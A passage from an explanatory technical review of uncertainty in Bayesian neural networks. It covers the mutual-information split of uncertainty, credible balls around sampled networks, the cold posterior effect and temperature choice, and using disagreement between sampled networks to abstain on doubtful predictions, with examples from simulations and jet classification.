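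| Probability that the networks give to label A | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| all 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The average probability is 0.5 in each of the last three rows, so the average alone cannot distinguish them. If all the networks output 0.5, they all give the two labels equal probability, and more data of the same kind would probably not help. If half output 0.99 and half output 0.01, each network strongly favors one label, but the training data did not determine which half is right.

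Small samples tend to understate the mutual information. When the networks disagree only slightly, the estimate from N independent networks is on average too low by about 1/N of the true value, or 10% for ten networks. A small sample can also miss predictions that only a small share of networks would make. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues raise this problem in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) for deep ensembles, which are sets of separately trained networks, typically five to ten.

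### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the split but argue that its parts do not measure what people think they measure. One of their examples is in the last two rows of the table. The mutual information is only 0.19 nats for a uniform distribution over all possible probabilities, less than a third of its value when the networks form two confident groups that disagree. Yet a uniform distribution is the usual way to express complete ignorance, so epistemic uncertainty should be highest there. In her doctoral thesis, *Representing and Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2025), Wimmer concludes that mutual information mainly captures conflict.

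They also object that the total, H(p̄), depends only on the average. It is the same whether the networks' probabilities are spread uniformly between 0 and 1 or split evenly between 0.99 and 0.01, although someone who knows that the probability is one of those two values knows a good deal more than someone who knows nothing about it.

They also require epistemic uncertainty to stay the same if all the probabilities shift by the same amount. Mutual information does not meet this requirement. If half the networks give a probability of 0.4 and half give 0.6, the mutual information is 0.02 nats. If half give 0.79 and half give 0.99, it is 0.06 nats, three times as much for the same gap.

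Some of these objections depend on what the number is used for. The uniform case and the two camps are equivalent to someone who must bet on the next label, and Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this argument. They also point out that Houlsby and colleagues, who proposed the split in 2011, wanted to choose which examples to label next. Conflict is the right thing to look for there, because one label can nearly settle which of two confident camps is right. The shift from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.79 and 0.99 also matters more than it seems to, because the odds differ by a factor of about 2 in the first pair and 26 in the second.

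The expected entropy is harder to defend, because it averages the networks' own estimates of the noise, which are only as good as the networks. If two labels are equally likely, the true entropy is 0.69. But if half the networks give the first label a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01, the expected entropy is only 0.06, and almost all the real noise appears as epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer and colleagues note that the expected entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

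Wimmer also questions whether total uncertainty can be the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. Total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum for someone who knows nothing yet. That maximum is log K for both, so the aleatoric part would have to be zero however noisy the data are. She cites studies in which the two estimates tended to rise and fall together, and a warning by Jiménez and colleagues that statements about aleatoric uncertainty are meaningful only when epistemic uncertainty is low.

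Using variance avoids one of these problems. For each label, p̄(1 − p̄) equals the average of p(1 − p) over the networks plus the variance of p across them, and this variance does not change when all the probabilities shift equally. However, it is still higher for the two camps (0.24) than for the uniform spread (0.08). *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites the critique but still describes the entropy split as arguably the most common entropy-based approach.

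Mutual information seems usable as a score for detecting unreliable predictions, since it ranks inputs by how much the sampled networks disagree and AUROC depends only on the ranking. Interpreting mutual information as the amount of missing knowledge, or the rest of the predictive entropy as the amount of noise, is much harder to defend.

### A ball around the mean prediction

A variance or an entropy belongs to one input at a time. To make a statement about the whole function, Bieringer and colleagues use a credible ball. They measure the distance between two functions by the root mean square difference over the inputs:

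‖g − h‖ = √( E[ (g(X) − h(X))² ] )

where X is a random input from the same source as the training inputs. The credible ball contains all functions within a radius τ of the posterior mean f̄, where τ is the smallest radius for which the ball holds more than a share 1 − α of the posterior. For a 95% ball, α = 0.05. To estimate the radius from samples, one computes the distance of each sampled network from the mean prediction over a set of validation inputs, and takes the 95% quantile of these distances.

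Because the distance is an average, being in the ball does little to limit a function's error at any single input. A function can be wrong by 0.1 on 1% of the inputs, exactly right on the rest, and still be only 0.01 from the truth. Errors in regions where X never falls don't affect the distance.

A ball that holds 95% of the posterior doesn't necessarily contain the true function 95% of the time, because a posterior can be narrow and centred on the wrong function. The ball's coverage is the share of repeated datasets for which it contains the truth. Bieringer and colleagues cite a Gaussian model in which coverage can fall to zero as data accumulate. Rousseau and Szabó showed in 2020 that multiplying the radius by a slowly growing factor fixes this in several classical models.

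### What theory guarantees about the ball

The theorem on credible balls by Bieringer and colleagues has one part about width and another about coverage. Both parts require a smaller λ than the oracle inequality did, namely λ = n/(mK₀) for some m ≥ 2.

Let A_n stand for the oracle inequality's limit on the excess risk, without its term for the failure probability δ. For large enough n, with a probability of at least 1 − α, the diameter of the ball is at most

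4 √( m A_n + (2mK/n) log(2/α) )

where K depends only on the size of the true function and on the noise. Call the square root s. The oracle inequality implies that most of the posterior lies within s of the true function, and so does the posterior mean. Most of the posterior therefore lies within 2s of the posterior mean, so the radius is at most 2s and the diameter at most 4s.

The ball thus shrinks about as fast as the error. For a network with one hidden layer of suitable width, one input and a true function that is not too jagged, the diameter falls at the rate n^(−1/3), where n is the number of data points, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data.

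Proving coverage takes the opposite kind of argument, because the radius must not be too small. Bieringer and colleagues manage this only for a radius computed from the weights. They choose a centre θ₀ in weight space and find the smallest distance from it that takes in more than 1 − α of the posterior. They multiply this distance by Δ, a number that limits how much the function can change when the weights change by one unit. The result, τ', is a radius for functions. If n is large enough and θ₀ does not depend on the data, the ball around the posterior mean with radius

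C √( log(BΔn) ) · τ'

contains the true function with a probability of at least 1 − α. Here B is the limit on the size of each weight and C is a large enough constant. A centre chosen from the data needs a larger factor. The network must also be somewhat larger than the one with the best predictions, so that its inability to match the true function exactly is minor compared with the spread of the posterior.

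The proof works in weight space because a uniform prior gives very little probability to a small region. Halving the region's width in all Q directions divides its prior probability by 2^Q. The data can offset this only up to a point, so the posterior cannot concentrate too closely around θ₀, and τ' cannot be too small.

This argument fails in prediction space because settings that compute similar functions can be far apart. The swapped networks from the earlier example compute the same function, yet all four of their weights differ by 2. Networks whose predictions are very close to the posterior mean may therefore make up a large part of the prior. The proof does not rule out the posterior concentrating on them, so the theorem does not rule out that the ball a user would compute in practice is too small.

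The enlarged ball can also be too big to be useful. Suppose that the true function is f(x) = x for inputs between −1 and 1, that the network has two ReLU units without biases, and that no weight can exceed 1 in size. Only two arrangements of the weights compute this function, and they differ only in which unit is which, so half the posterior gathers around each as data accumulate. The distance between them is 8 if we add up the absolute differences between their weights, as the paper does for networks with one hidden layer. A region with 95% of the posterior must reach both, so its radius is at least about 4 wherever its centre is. Since Δ is at least 1 here, τ' is also at least about 4. But no network of this shape can differ from f(x) = x by more than 3, so the ball contains all of them, however much data there is. Larger networks have many more such arrangements and probably have the same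 problem.

The linear model is the favourable case because, if no combination of inputs is redundant, similar functions must have similar weights, so the two radii differ by at most a constant factor. Bieringer and colleagues simulated 200 points from a line with two coefficients, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. In all 100 repetitions, the balls contained the true line, even without enlargement. The average radius was 0.118 for MALA, 0.155 for the version with an uncorrected batch test, and 0.117 for csMALA.

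These radii are much wider than necessary. An ordinary least-squares line would have a root mean square error of about 0.01 in this setting. The MALA run used λ = n, which corresponds to a noise variance of 0.5, while the true variance was 0.01.

### The simulation with a gap in the data

The main simulation asks a network to learn a curve with one input:

f(x) = 1.5(x + 0.5)² for x < 0
f(x) = 0.3 sin(10x − 2) + 0.5 for x ≥ 0

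The 10,000 training points lie in two intervals separated by a gap from −0.2 to 0.2, so the sampled networks should disagree in the gap. Plots of 100 networks from each sampler show that their outputs do spread out there.

Bieringer and colleagues ran ten chains for each setting and compared them with a network trained by Adam. All methods computed gradients on random batches, but MALA used the full training set for its acceptance test. On 10,000 new points from the same two intervals, single draws from every sampler had a larger error than the Adam network. Draws from csMALA were substantially better than those from the uncorrected sampler.

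Averaging the sampled networks' predictions removed the disadvantage of a single draw. With small batches, MALA's posterior mean did better than Adam, and csMALA's was about as good as Adam. With moderate batches, all three performed similarly. This is expected from the identity for squared errors, because averaging removes the error that comes from a single draw's distance from the mean. However, the comparison is between an average of 20 networks and a single network trained with Adam, so it does not show that sampling is better than training several networks with Adam and averaging them.

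To test the credible balls, the team estimated the radius of the ball that should contain 99.5% of the posterior, then checked for each chain whether the true function was inside that ball. It was inside for all ten chains with every sampler and batch size.

The published description of the radius is ambiguous. The formula uses root mean square distances, as in the definition of the ball, but the text refers to mean squared distances and compares the radius with the mean squared error of the posterior mean. The results fit squared distances better. If the distances are squared, MALA's radius of 0.00142 at ρ = 0.1 means that the outermost sampled networks differ from the mean by about 0.04, or twice the standard deviation of the noise.

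The radii vary a great deal between samplers. The settings of λ suggest a simpler explanation than the correction term, which Bieringer and colleagues credit with making csMALA's credible sets more precise than the uncorrected ones. MALA ran with λ = n, the uncorrected sampler with λ = ρn and csMALA with λ = (2 − ρ)n. The team also tuned csMALA's correction factor ζ to values far below 1, which, for small losses, makes the chain behave as if λ were multiplied by ρ. For a bell-shaped posterior, squared distances from the mean are proportional to 1/λ, so we can predict the other radii from MALA's.

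| ρ | Sampler | λ in effect | Predicted radius (thousandths) | Reported radius (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MALA | 10,000 | | 1.42 ± 0.16 |
| 0.1 | uncorrected | 1,000 | 14.2 | 13.5 ± 1.4 |
| 0.1 | csMALA | 1,900 | 7.5 | 7.72 ± 0.82 |
| 0.3 | MALA | 10,000 | | 1.10 ± 0.15 |
| 0.3 | uncorrected | 3,000 | 3.7 | 3.70 ± 0.51 |
| 0.3 | csMALA | 5,100 | 2.2 | 2.15 ± 0.23 |

The agreement is close. The predictions are inferred from the published settings and are not in the paper, but they suggest that csMALA's balls were narrower than the uncorrected sampler's mainly because csMALA ran at a lower temperature. The correction seems to matter more in another experiment. When the training set grew while the average batch stayed at 1,000 points, the error of the posterior mean kept falling for MALA and csMALA but not for the uncorrected sampler. Temperature is a less likely explanation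 there, because csMALA's effective λ could not have doubled over that range.

### Why every ball contained the truth

Coverage of 100% can simply mean that the balls are too large. MALA's λ of 10,000 corresponds to a noise variance of 0.5, while the true variance was 0.0004, so MALA sampled a posterior 1,250 times hotter than the Bayesian one. The other two samplers used even higher temperatures. If distances scale as they did in the table, MALA's balls were about 35 times as wide as Bayesian ones would have been. This probably explains the excess coverage, though Bieringer and colleagues say only that the uncertainty estimates remain conservative.

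Ten chains are also too few to check 99.5% coverage. A method with a true coverage of 75% would still succeed in all ten about 6% of the time. Coverage also describes results over repeated datasets, but the paper counts repeated chains. If all ten chains used the same training set, they show how much the sampler varies but not how often the margin of error would miss the true value because of an unlucky dataset.

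The theorem on credible balls does not guarantee the result either, because these chains ran at a far larger λ than the theorem or the oracle inequality allows.

The validation inputs came from the two intervals with training data, so neither the radii nor the coverage accounts for the gap between them. The true curve drops abruptly from 0.375 to 0.227 at x = 0, inside the gap, and the training data contain no sign of this drop. The plots show that the networks disagree in the gap, which is a useful warning, but the experiment did not measure whether their spread there was wide enough to contain the curve.

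## Which temperature should be used?

The inverse temperature λ sets the width of the posterior, and so the size of every margin of error computed from it. Neural-network researchers usually quote a temperature T instead, where T = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For a classifier with the usual training loss, T = n/λ, and a temperature of 0.1 has the same effect on the likelihood as ten copies of every training example. Statisticians often recommend temperatures above 1, while people who sample neural networks mostly prefer temperatures below 1. In *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024) say the two groups disagree because statisticians mainly want a posterior that describes the unknown parameters well, while neural-network researchers want good predictions.

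### Tempering the likelihood or the whole posterior

A Gibbs posterior applies λ to the training loss and leaves the prior alone. In terms of T, its density is proportional to

likelihood^(1/T) × prior

Many papers on neural networks temper the prior as well:

(likelihood × prior)^(1/T)

*The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (Pitas and Arbel, 2023) calls the first version "tempered" and the second "cold", but most authors call either version cold if T is below 1.

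With a flat prior, such as the uniform prior in the csMALA simulation, the two versions are the same, because a constant raised to a power is still a constant. If the prior is a bell curve around zero with variance v, raising it to the power 1/T gives a bell curve with variance Tv, so tempering everything has the same effect as tempering the likelihood and narrowing the prior.

For a fixed prior, the difference can be large. Suppose someone measures an unknown number once, with noise of variance 1, and gets 2. The prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian posterior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. At T = 0.1, tempering both the likelihood and the prior keeps the mean at 1 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.22. Tempering only the likelihood moves the mean to 1.82, close to the measurement, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

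### Ways to set λ

Bieringer and colleagues recommend λ = n/K₀, based on their oracle inequality. This choice makes the guaranteed upper limit on the excess risk shrink almost as fast as possible as data accumulate. But the user doesn't know K₀, and the theorem has to cover unfavourable cases. In the csMALA simulation, the recommended posterior is about 250,000 times hotter than the Bayesian one. The formula seems more useful as advice to increase λ in proportion to n than as a way to choose λ's value.

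SafeBayes, an algorithm by the statistician Peter Grünwald, looks for a λ that protects against a wrong model. It goes through the data in order, predicts each example from a posterior based on the earlier ones, and adds up the losses. According to *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021), it then picks the λ that minimises a close variant of this total. The aim is a posterior that concentrates on the best available weights θ† as data accumulate. Proofs of such concentration usually require that, for all weights θ,

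E[ ( p(y|x, θ) / p(y|x, θ†) )^(1/T) ] ≤ 1

where the average is over new examples. If θ† describes the data exactly, the condition holds at T = 1, because the true probabilities cancel the denominator and the rest adds up to one. If no weights describe the data exactly, the condition can fail at T = 1, but for many wrong models it holds at a high enough temperature. SafeBayes therefore only considers temperatures of 1 and above.

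A more concentrated posterior does not always give better predictions, as Ng and colleagues point out. If the true probability of a label is 0.5 and every network gives it either 0.1 or 0.9, averaging the two kinds of network equally gives the correct probability, which no single network does.

Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin instead choose λ so that credible sets have the right coverage. Their algorithm draws new datasets from the original one with replacement and computes a posterior for each. It then counts how often a 95% credible set contains the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the unknown truth. If the share is below 95%, the algorithm lowers λ to widen the posterior, and if it is above, it raises λ. In the earlier example with 100 measurements and a flat prior, this would give λ = 50 for a noise variance of 1 and λ = 12.5 for a noise variance of 4, without the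 user having to know the variance.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested several methods for choosing λ on models that were wrong in various ways. Coverage calibration tended to give the best coverage, which it is designed to do. In some examples the model was so wrong that no λ could compensate.

Both algorithms require sampling many posteriors. For a deep network, sampling just one can take days, so Ng and colleagues consider these methods impractical for such networks. A network's weights also have no unique true values, so the coverage of a credible set would have to refer to predictions.

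Most people who sample neural networks use held-out data to choose the temperature. They run chains at several temperatures and keep the temperature with the best held-out score. This optimises whatever the score measures, usually accuracy or log-likelihood. It requires a separate set of chains for each temperature.

Ng and colleagues avoid the extra chains by treating the temperature as one more number to learn. They define a tempered model,

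p(y|x, θ, T) = p(y|x, θ)^(1/T) / Σ_k p(k|x, θ)^(1/T)

and train θ and T together by ordinary gradient descent, until the fit to a validation set stops improving. Then they sample the posterior once, at the temperature they found. For a network that predicts a number, the tempered model is a bell curve whose variance is T times the assumed noise variance, so learning T amounts to estimating the noise. On larger classifiers this was eight times as fast as trying nine temperatures, with predictions about as good. The team proved a supporting result only for linear regression.

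Unlike the temperature scaling of Guo and colleagues, this method learns the weights and the temperature together, which Ng and colleagues found essential.

### The cold posterior effect

If the prior and the likelihood describe a user's beliefs correctly, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that it did not. They used a stochastic-gradient method similar to SGHMC to sample two networks, a 20-layer image classifier (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

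For the image classifier, accuracy and log-likelihood both improved markedly when T fell below 0.1 and stayed good down to T = 0.0001, where the 50,000 training images count as 500 million. The averaged predictions of networks sampled at these low temperatures were also better than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way, which had an accuracy of 92.2%. The averaged predictions at T = 1 were worse than the single network's. For the film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

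Wenzel and colleagues also found that many earlier papers had used cold posteriors without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published work in which a deep network performed well at T = 1.

Ng and colleagues later repeated the image experiment with a similar sampler. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The last column is for the best of nine temperatures.

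| Dataset | Ordinary training | T = 1 | Learned T | Best of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10, original images | 84.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-10, with altered copies | 91.9 | 88.4 | 92.8 | 92.8 |

Cooling gained 4.4 percentage points when training included altered copies of the images and 0.8 points when it did not. On a dataset of concrete strengths, T = 1 had the lowest squared error, so cooling does not always help.

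### Why might cooling help?

Sampling errors could explain why temperatures below 1 work best. The method that Wenzel and colleagues used has no acceptance test, so its errors might do most harm at T = 1. They compared it with HMC on small networks, using labels generated by a network drawn from the prior, so that T = 1 was the best temperature by construction. Both samplers did best at T = 1. On CIFAR-10, temperatures below 1 stayed best for every batch size from 32 to 256. The chains also passed two checks on the size of their momenta and gradients.

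This evidence is weaker for the large networks than for the small ones, which had only ten units per layer. A chain can also pass a check on gradients before it has reached its posterior. A related check passed far too early in the teacher experiment of Piccioli and colleagues.

Data augmentation is another possible cause. During training, people often flip or crop each image at random, so the network trains on many versions of it. Nobody knows how many independent examples these versions are equivalent to, and the usual loss averages over them. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (Fortuin, Ober and colleagues, 2021) found that the effect almost disappeared in a ResNet trained without augmentation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), an HMC study, attributed most of the effect to augmentation.

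But augmentation can't be the whole explanation, because the film-review network used none. Kapoor and colleagues worked out in 2022 how to correct the likelihood for the number of copies, but according to Ng and colleagues, the correction did not remove the effect completely. Nabarro and colleagues built augmentation into a proper likelihood, and the effect remained.

Laurence Aitchison proposed a third explanation, based on how benchmark datasets are made. Their creators often keep an image only if several annotators agree on its label. If three people label an image independently, and each chooses "cat" with probability p, the probability that all three choose it is p³. The right likelihood is then the usual one raised to the third power, which corresponds to T = 1/3. By this simple calculation, a temperature of 0.01 would correspond to a hundred annotators per image.

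Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, give a version of the argument without that limit. They think the usual priors greatly overestimate the label noise in clean datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. Someone who expects to learn almost nothing from relabelling the training images does not believe the labels are as noisy as the model assumes, so a colder posterior may describe their beliefs better.

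A network that predicts a number has a separate noise setting that T could rescale, but a classifier does not, and this led to a dispute about whether a cold posterior can still be Bayesian. In *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020), Wilson and Izmailov found the benefit of cooling neither surprising nor discouraging, since a user who knows that the model is wrong should account for that. Wenzel and colleagues replied that changing the likelihood alone cannot turn a cold posterior into an ordinary one. The difficulty is that probabilities raised to a power no longer add up to one. At T = 0.5 they are squared, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.49 and 0.09, which add up to 0.58.

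Dividing the tempered label probabilities by their sum makes them add up to one again, but the sum depends on the weights, so the prior must be multiplied by it to keep the posterior the same. For two labels at T = 0.5, the sum is 0.98 for a network that gives probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.5 for one that gives 0.5 and 0.5. The new prior therefore favours the confident network by a factor of almost two for every training input. A cold posterior is then an ordinary posterior for someone who expects clean labels and confident networks. Whether a prior may depend on the training inputs is a matter of taste, but this interpretation makes the objection that cold posteriors count the data several times much weaker.

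The original prior may also contribute to the effect. Wenzel and colleagues drew networks from their bell-curve prior and found that a typical network assigned the same few labels to nearly all the CIFAR-10 images. Changing the prior's variance did not remove the effect. Fortuin and colleagues tried priors with other shapes. In fully connected networks, priors that allow a few very large weights predicted better than the bell curve, and the effect disappeared. In a ResNet, the prior that improved predictions most gave neighbouring weights in an image filter similar values, but it made the effect slightly stronger. So a poor prior can cause the effect in small networks, but improving the prior does not necessarily remove it in large ones.

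Yijie Zhang and colleagues, in a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), connect these explanations through underfitting. With only the likelihood tempered, the average training loss of the sampled networks changes with λ at the rate

d/dλ E[R_n(θ)] = −Var[R_n(θ)]

Cooling lowers the average training loss unless every sampled network has the same loss, because the variance is otherwise positive. If cooling also improves predictions on new data, the posterior at T = 1 could have done better on both, which Zhang and colleagues call underfitting. A wrong prior, a wrong likelihood or data augmentation will make cooling improve predictions only if it makes the posterior underfit. This result follows almost directly from the definition of underfitting, so it describes when cooling helps better than it explains why a particular network underfits.

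The number of weights, d, is a plausible reason, because a typical draw from a bell-shaped posterior has a training loss about d/(2λ) above the minimum. A ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so with 50,000 images the excess would be 2.7 at T = 1, more than the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten labels, and 0.027 at T = 0.01. The real excess at T = 1 must be much smaller, because the sampled networks classify most images correctly and many directions in weight space hardly affect the loss. But the estimate fits another finding by Wenzel and colleagues, that the best temperature fell as they made networks deeper or wider.

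Pitas and Arbel doubt that temperature merely corrects a wrong noise level or prior. They trained ten networks on each of four image datasets and fitted a Gaussian distribution, called a Laplace approximation, around each network's weights. The ten networks for each dataset were about equally accurate, but the error rates of their approximations differed considerably, even with the same data, prior and temperature. The best temperature therefore also depends on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Pitas and Arbel see a simpler reason to tune T, which is that Bayesian theory does not guarantee the best test score from a finite dataset. The PAC-Bayes bounds that do limit the expected error contain a λ that can differ from the Bayesian value.

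Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on one cause. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both samplers and priors. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) adds a case in which inexact inference is responsible. It studies an approximation that takes little compute, ignores correlations between weights, and can make predictions too uncertain. Tempering the whole posterior to a suitable T below 1 restored the exact Bayesian predictions, because it narrowed the approximation without moving its centre. A low temperature can therefore compensate for a particular approximation, but the same setting could make a more accurate sampler overconfident.

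Together, the experiments suggest that several causes combine, in proportions that vary with the network and the data. T = 1 is the right choice if the user believes the prior and the noise model. If the prior was chosen for convenience and the labels are cleaner than the model assumes, there is little reason to insist on T = 1.

### The best temperature for warnings

Nearly all of this dispute is about the predictions themselves. But detecting unreliable predictions requires the sampled networks to disagree where their predictions are unreliable, and cooling reduces disagreement. In a small region of weight space where the network's output is close to linear in its weights, the standard deviation of the outputs is proportional to √T if both the likelihood and the prior are tempered. At T = 0.0001, it is a hundredth of its value under the Bayesian posterior (T = 1).

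A smaller spread does not by itself make a detector worse, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if a linear model f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ has a Gaussian prior of variance 1 on each weight, and x₂ was zero in all the training data, then the data do not constrain θ₂. At T = 1, the predictions for the unfamiliar input (0, 1) therefore have a standard deviation of 1. Lowering T to 0.01, with the prior tempered as well as the loss, reduces this to 0.1. The standard deviation for every other input also falls tenfold, so the ranking stays the same, but an alarm threshold chosen at T = 1 would now be far too high.

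Tempering only the likelihood, however, leaves the standard deviation for (0, 1) at 1, because the prior alone determines θ₂. For familiar inputs such as (1, 0), the standard deviation falls about tenfold if data are plentiful. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore grows, and in this model a colder posterior would detect unfamiliar inputs better. The choice between the two kinds of tempering could matter a lot for this task, though papers on cold posteriors often treat it as a detail.

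At low temperatures, MCMC samples concentrate on the weights with the lowest loss. If these weights form one small region, the sampled networks become copies of a single trained network and their predictions no longer disagree. In Pitas and Arbel's experiments, accuracy was almost always highest at the coldest temperatures, where their approximation collapses to a single network. Calibration was often best at a higher temperature, but on every dataset except Fashion-MNIST, better calibration meant lower accuracy.

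Chains that settle in different regions of weight space can still make different predictions at a low temperature, much like separately trained networks. This may be why Wenzel and colleagues got better results by averaging predictions over low-temperature samples than by using a single trained network.

Fortuin and colleagues measured accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs over a range of temperatures, using five chains for each setting and 250 sampled networks per chain. They tempered both the prior and the likelihood. With the usual bell-curve prior, cooling below T = 1 had these effects:

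| Network and training data | Accuracy | Calibration | Detection of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | better | worse | worse |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | better | better | worse |
| Convolutional, MNIST | better | worse | worse |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | better | better | worse |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | better | worse | better |

In all four experiments with smaller networks, the temperature that gave the best predictions was not the best for detecting unreliable ones. For the ResNet, the same temperature was best for both. At T = 1, the ResNet probably fits the photographs so poorly that the sampled networks disagree even about familiar ones, which makes disagreement less useful for identifying unfamiliar ones. If so, lowering the temperature helps detection by reducing disagreement about familiar photographs.

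The calibration result for the ResNet conflicts with that of Wenzel and colleagues, who reported better calibration at low temperatures for the same architecture and dataset. Different test inputs may explain the conflict. Fortuin and colleagues tested the calibration of their MNIST networks on rotated digits, which are harder to classify than ordinary digits, and may also have used altered photographs for CIFAR-10.

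*Priors Matter* (2025) reports a similar tension for programs that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. On the MinAtar games, these programs played clearly better at lower temperatures, even though a cold posterior understates the uncertainty they can use to decide which actions to explore. The understated uncertainty may still have been enough to rank the actions, although the better predictions could also explain the result.

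A user who wants warnings of unreliable predictions should therefore choose the temperature by testing how good the warnings are. Held-out data contain wrong answers, so the user can easily compute the AUROC for telling them from right ones at each temperature. The user can first check whether the temperature affects disagreement at all, since in AdamMCMC it had hardly any effect. To test warnings about unfamiliar inputs, the user has to collect examples, such as images of clothing for a digit classifier, and the temperature that works best on those may not be the best for the inputs the network receives later.

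## Does disagreement between sampled networks flag errors and unfamiliar inputs?

The simplest way to use an uncertainty score u(x) for an input x is to set a threshold t. The system gives its prediction if u(x) is at most t, and otherwise abstains, for instance by passing the case to a person. This rule works if the withheld predictions are wrong more often than the ones given.

### Refusing the most doubtful predictions

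Suppose that a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and that 70 of the errors are among the 200 predictions with the highest disagreement scores. Refusing those 200 leaves 30 errors in 800 predictions, so the error rate falls from 10% to 3.75%, but 130 correct predictions are also refused. Refusing 200 predictions at random would remove about 20 errors and leave the error rate at about 10%.

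The system's coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those answers. This coverage is unrelated to the coverage of a credible set. A risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every coverage from 0 to 100%. The table adds some thresholds to the example.

| Predictions refused | Errors among them | Coverage | Risk | Risk with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
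| 100 | 45 | 90% | 6.1% | 0% |
| 200 | 70 | 80% | 3.75% | 0% |
| 400 | 88 | 60% | 2.0% | 0% |

A random score gives a flat risk curve at 10%. A perfect score ranks all the errors first for refusal, so the risk reaches zero at 90% coverage. If the order within each group of refusals is random, the score in the table has an AUROC of about 84%.

The best threshold depends on what errors and refusals cost. Suppose an error costs ten times as much as having a person check the case, and the person is always right. Raising the number of refusals from 100 to 200 is then worthwhile, because it adds 100 checks but prevents 25 errors, which would cost as much as 250 checks. Going from 200 to 400 is not, because it adds 200 checks and prevents only 18 more errors, which would cost as much as 180 checks.

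People sometimes summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage. In this example, it would be 10% for a random score and 0.5% for a perfect one. The area depends on the quality of both the score and the classifier. A classifier with an error rate of 3% and a random score has a flat curve at 3%, so its risk at 80% coverage is lower than that of the classifier in the table. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it helps to read the two measures together.

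Users normally choose the threshold on held-out examples, and the resulting risk is a fair estimate only for inputs from the same source. If a digit classifier receives 100 letters along with the 1,000 digits, every answer it gives for a letter is wrong. If the score treats letters like ordinary digits, 20 of them are refused, and the risk rises from 3.75% on the digits alone to 12.5%. If 90 letters are refused, the risk is 4.9%. A score that detects errors well on familiar inputs can therefore still let through many wrong answers on unfamiliar ones.

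### Low confidence and disagreement are different scores

A set of sampled networks gives at least two kinds of score. One is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, such as its entropy or one minus its largest probability. Another is the disagreement between the networks, such as the mutual information or the spread of their probabilities.

Disagreement alone can miss errors caused by noise. If a digit is so smudged that every network gives 50% to a 3 and 50% to an 8, the prediction is wrong half the time even though the networks agree. When noise causes most of the errors, the averaged prediction should be a better guide to them than disagreement, and any single well-trained network may already provide most of that information.

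Disagreement is more likely to help detect unfamiliar inputs than errors. Networks trained on digits should disagree more about a letter than about a smudged digit if the training data left them free to differ on letters. They may not differ, so this needs testing. For the same reason, a good result for the averaged prediction is not evidence about disagreement, though the two are easily confused in claims about Bayesian networks.

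### Jets that the networks misclassify

The jet experiment in the AdamMCMC paper measured disagreement directly. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produce jets, each a spray of particles that originates from a single particle. Physicists who study the Higgs boson want to separate jets from top quarks from a background of jets from lighter quarks.

Bieringer and colleagues trained a classifier called ParticleNet on 600,000 jets of each kind. It represents a jet by up to 128 of its particles, links each particle to its 16 nearest neighbours, and combines the features of linked particles in three successive layers. The network has 366,160 weights and outputs a probability for each of the two classes.

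After burn-in, the team kept ten networks from each chain and ran them on 400,000 test jets. For each jet, they computed the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles of the ten probabilities. They then divided the jets into four groups by true class and whether the averaged prediction was right.

The spread was most noticeable for misclassified jets of both classes. It was already substantial at σ = 1, the lowest noise level compared, and rose further with σ. The networks also disagreed much more about jets from JetClass, a broader dataset with ten types of jet, although the paper gives no figure. JetClass includes jets from top quarks, so some of these inputs may have been familiar types of jet from a different simulation.

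The experiment covered both errors and unfamiliar inputs, but its sampler only approximated MCMC because it ran the acceptance test on batches. The paper compares the typical spread in each group but reports neither an AUROC nor a risk-coverage curve, so it does not show how well a threshold on the spread would have worked. Two groups can have very different medians and still overlap. Suppose that 24,000 of the 400,000 jets are misclassified, and that a tenth of the correctly classified jets have a spread above the median for the misclassified ones. Rejecting every prediction above that median would remove 12,000 errors, but also 37,600 correct predictions.

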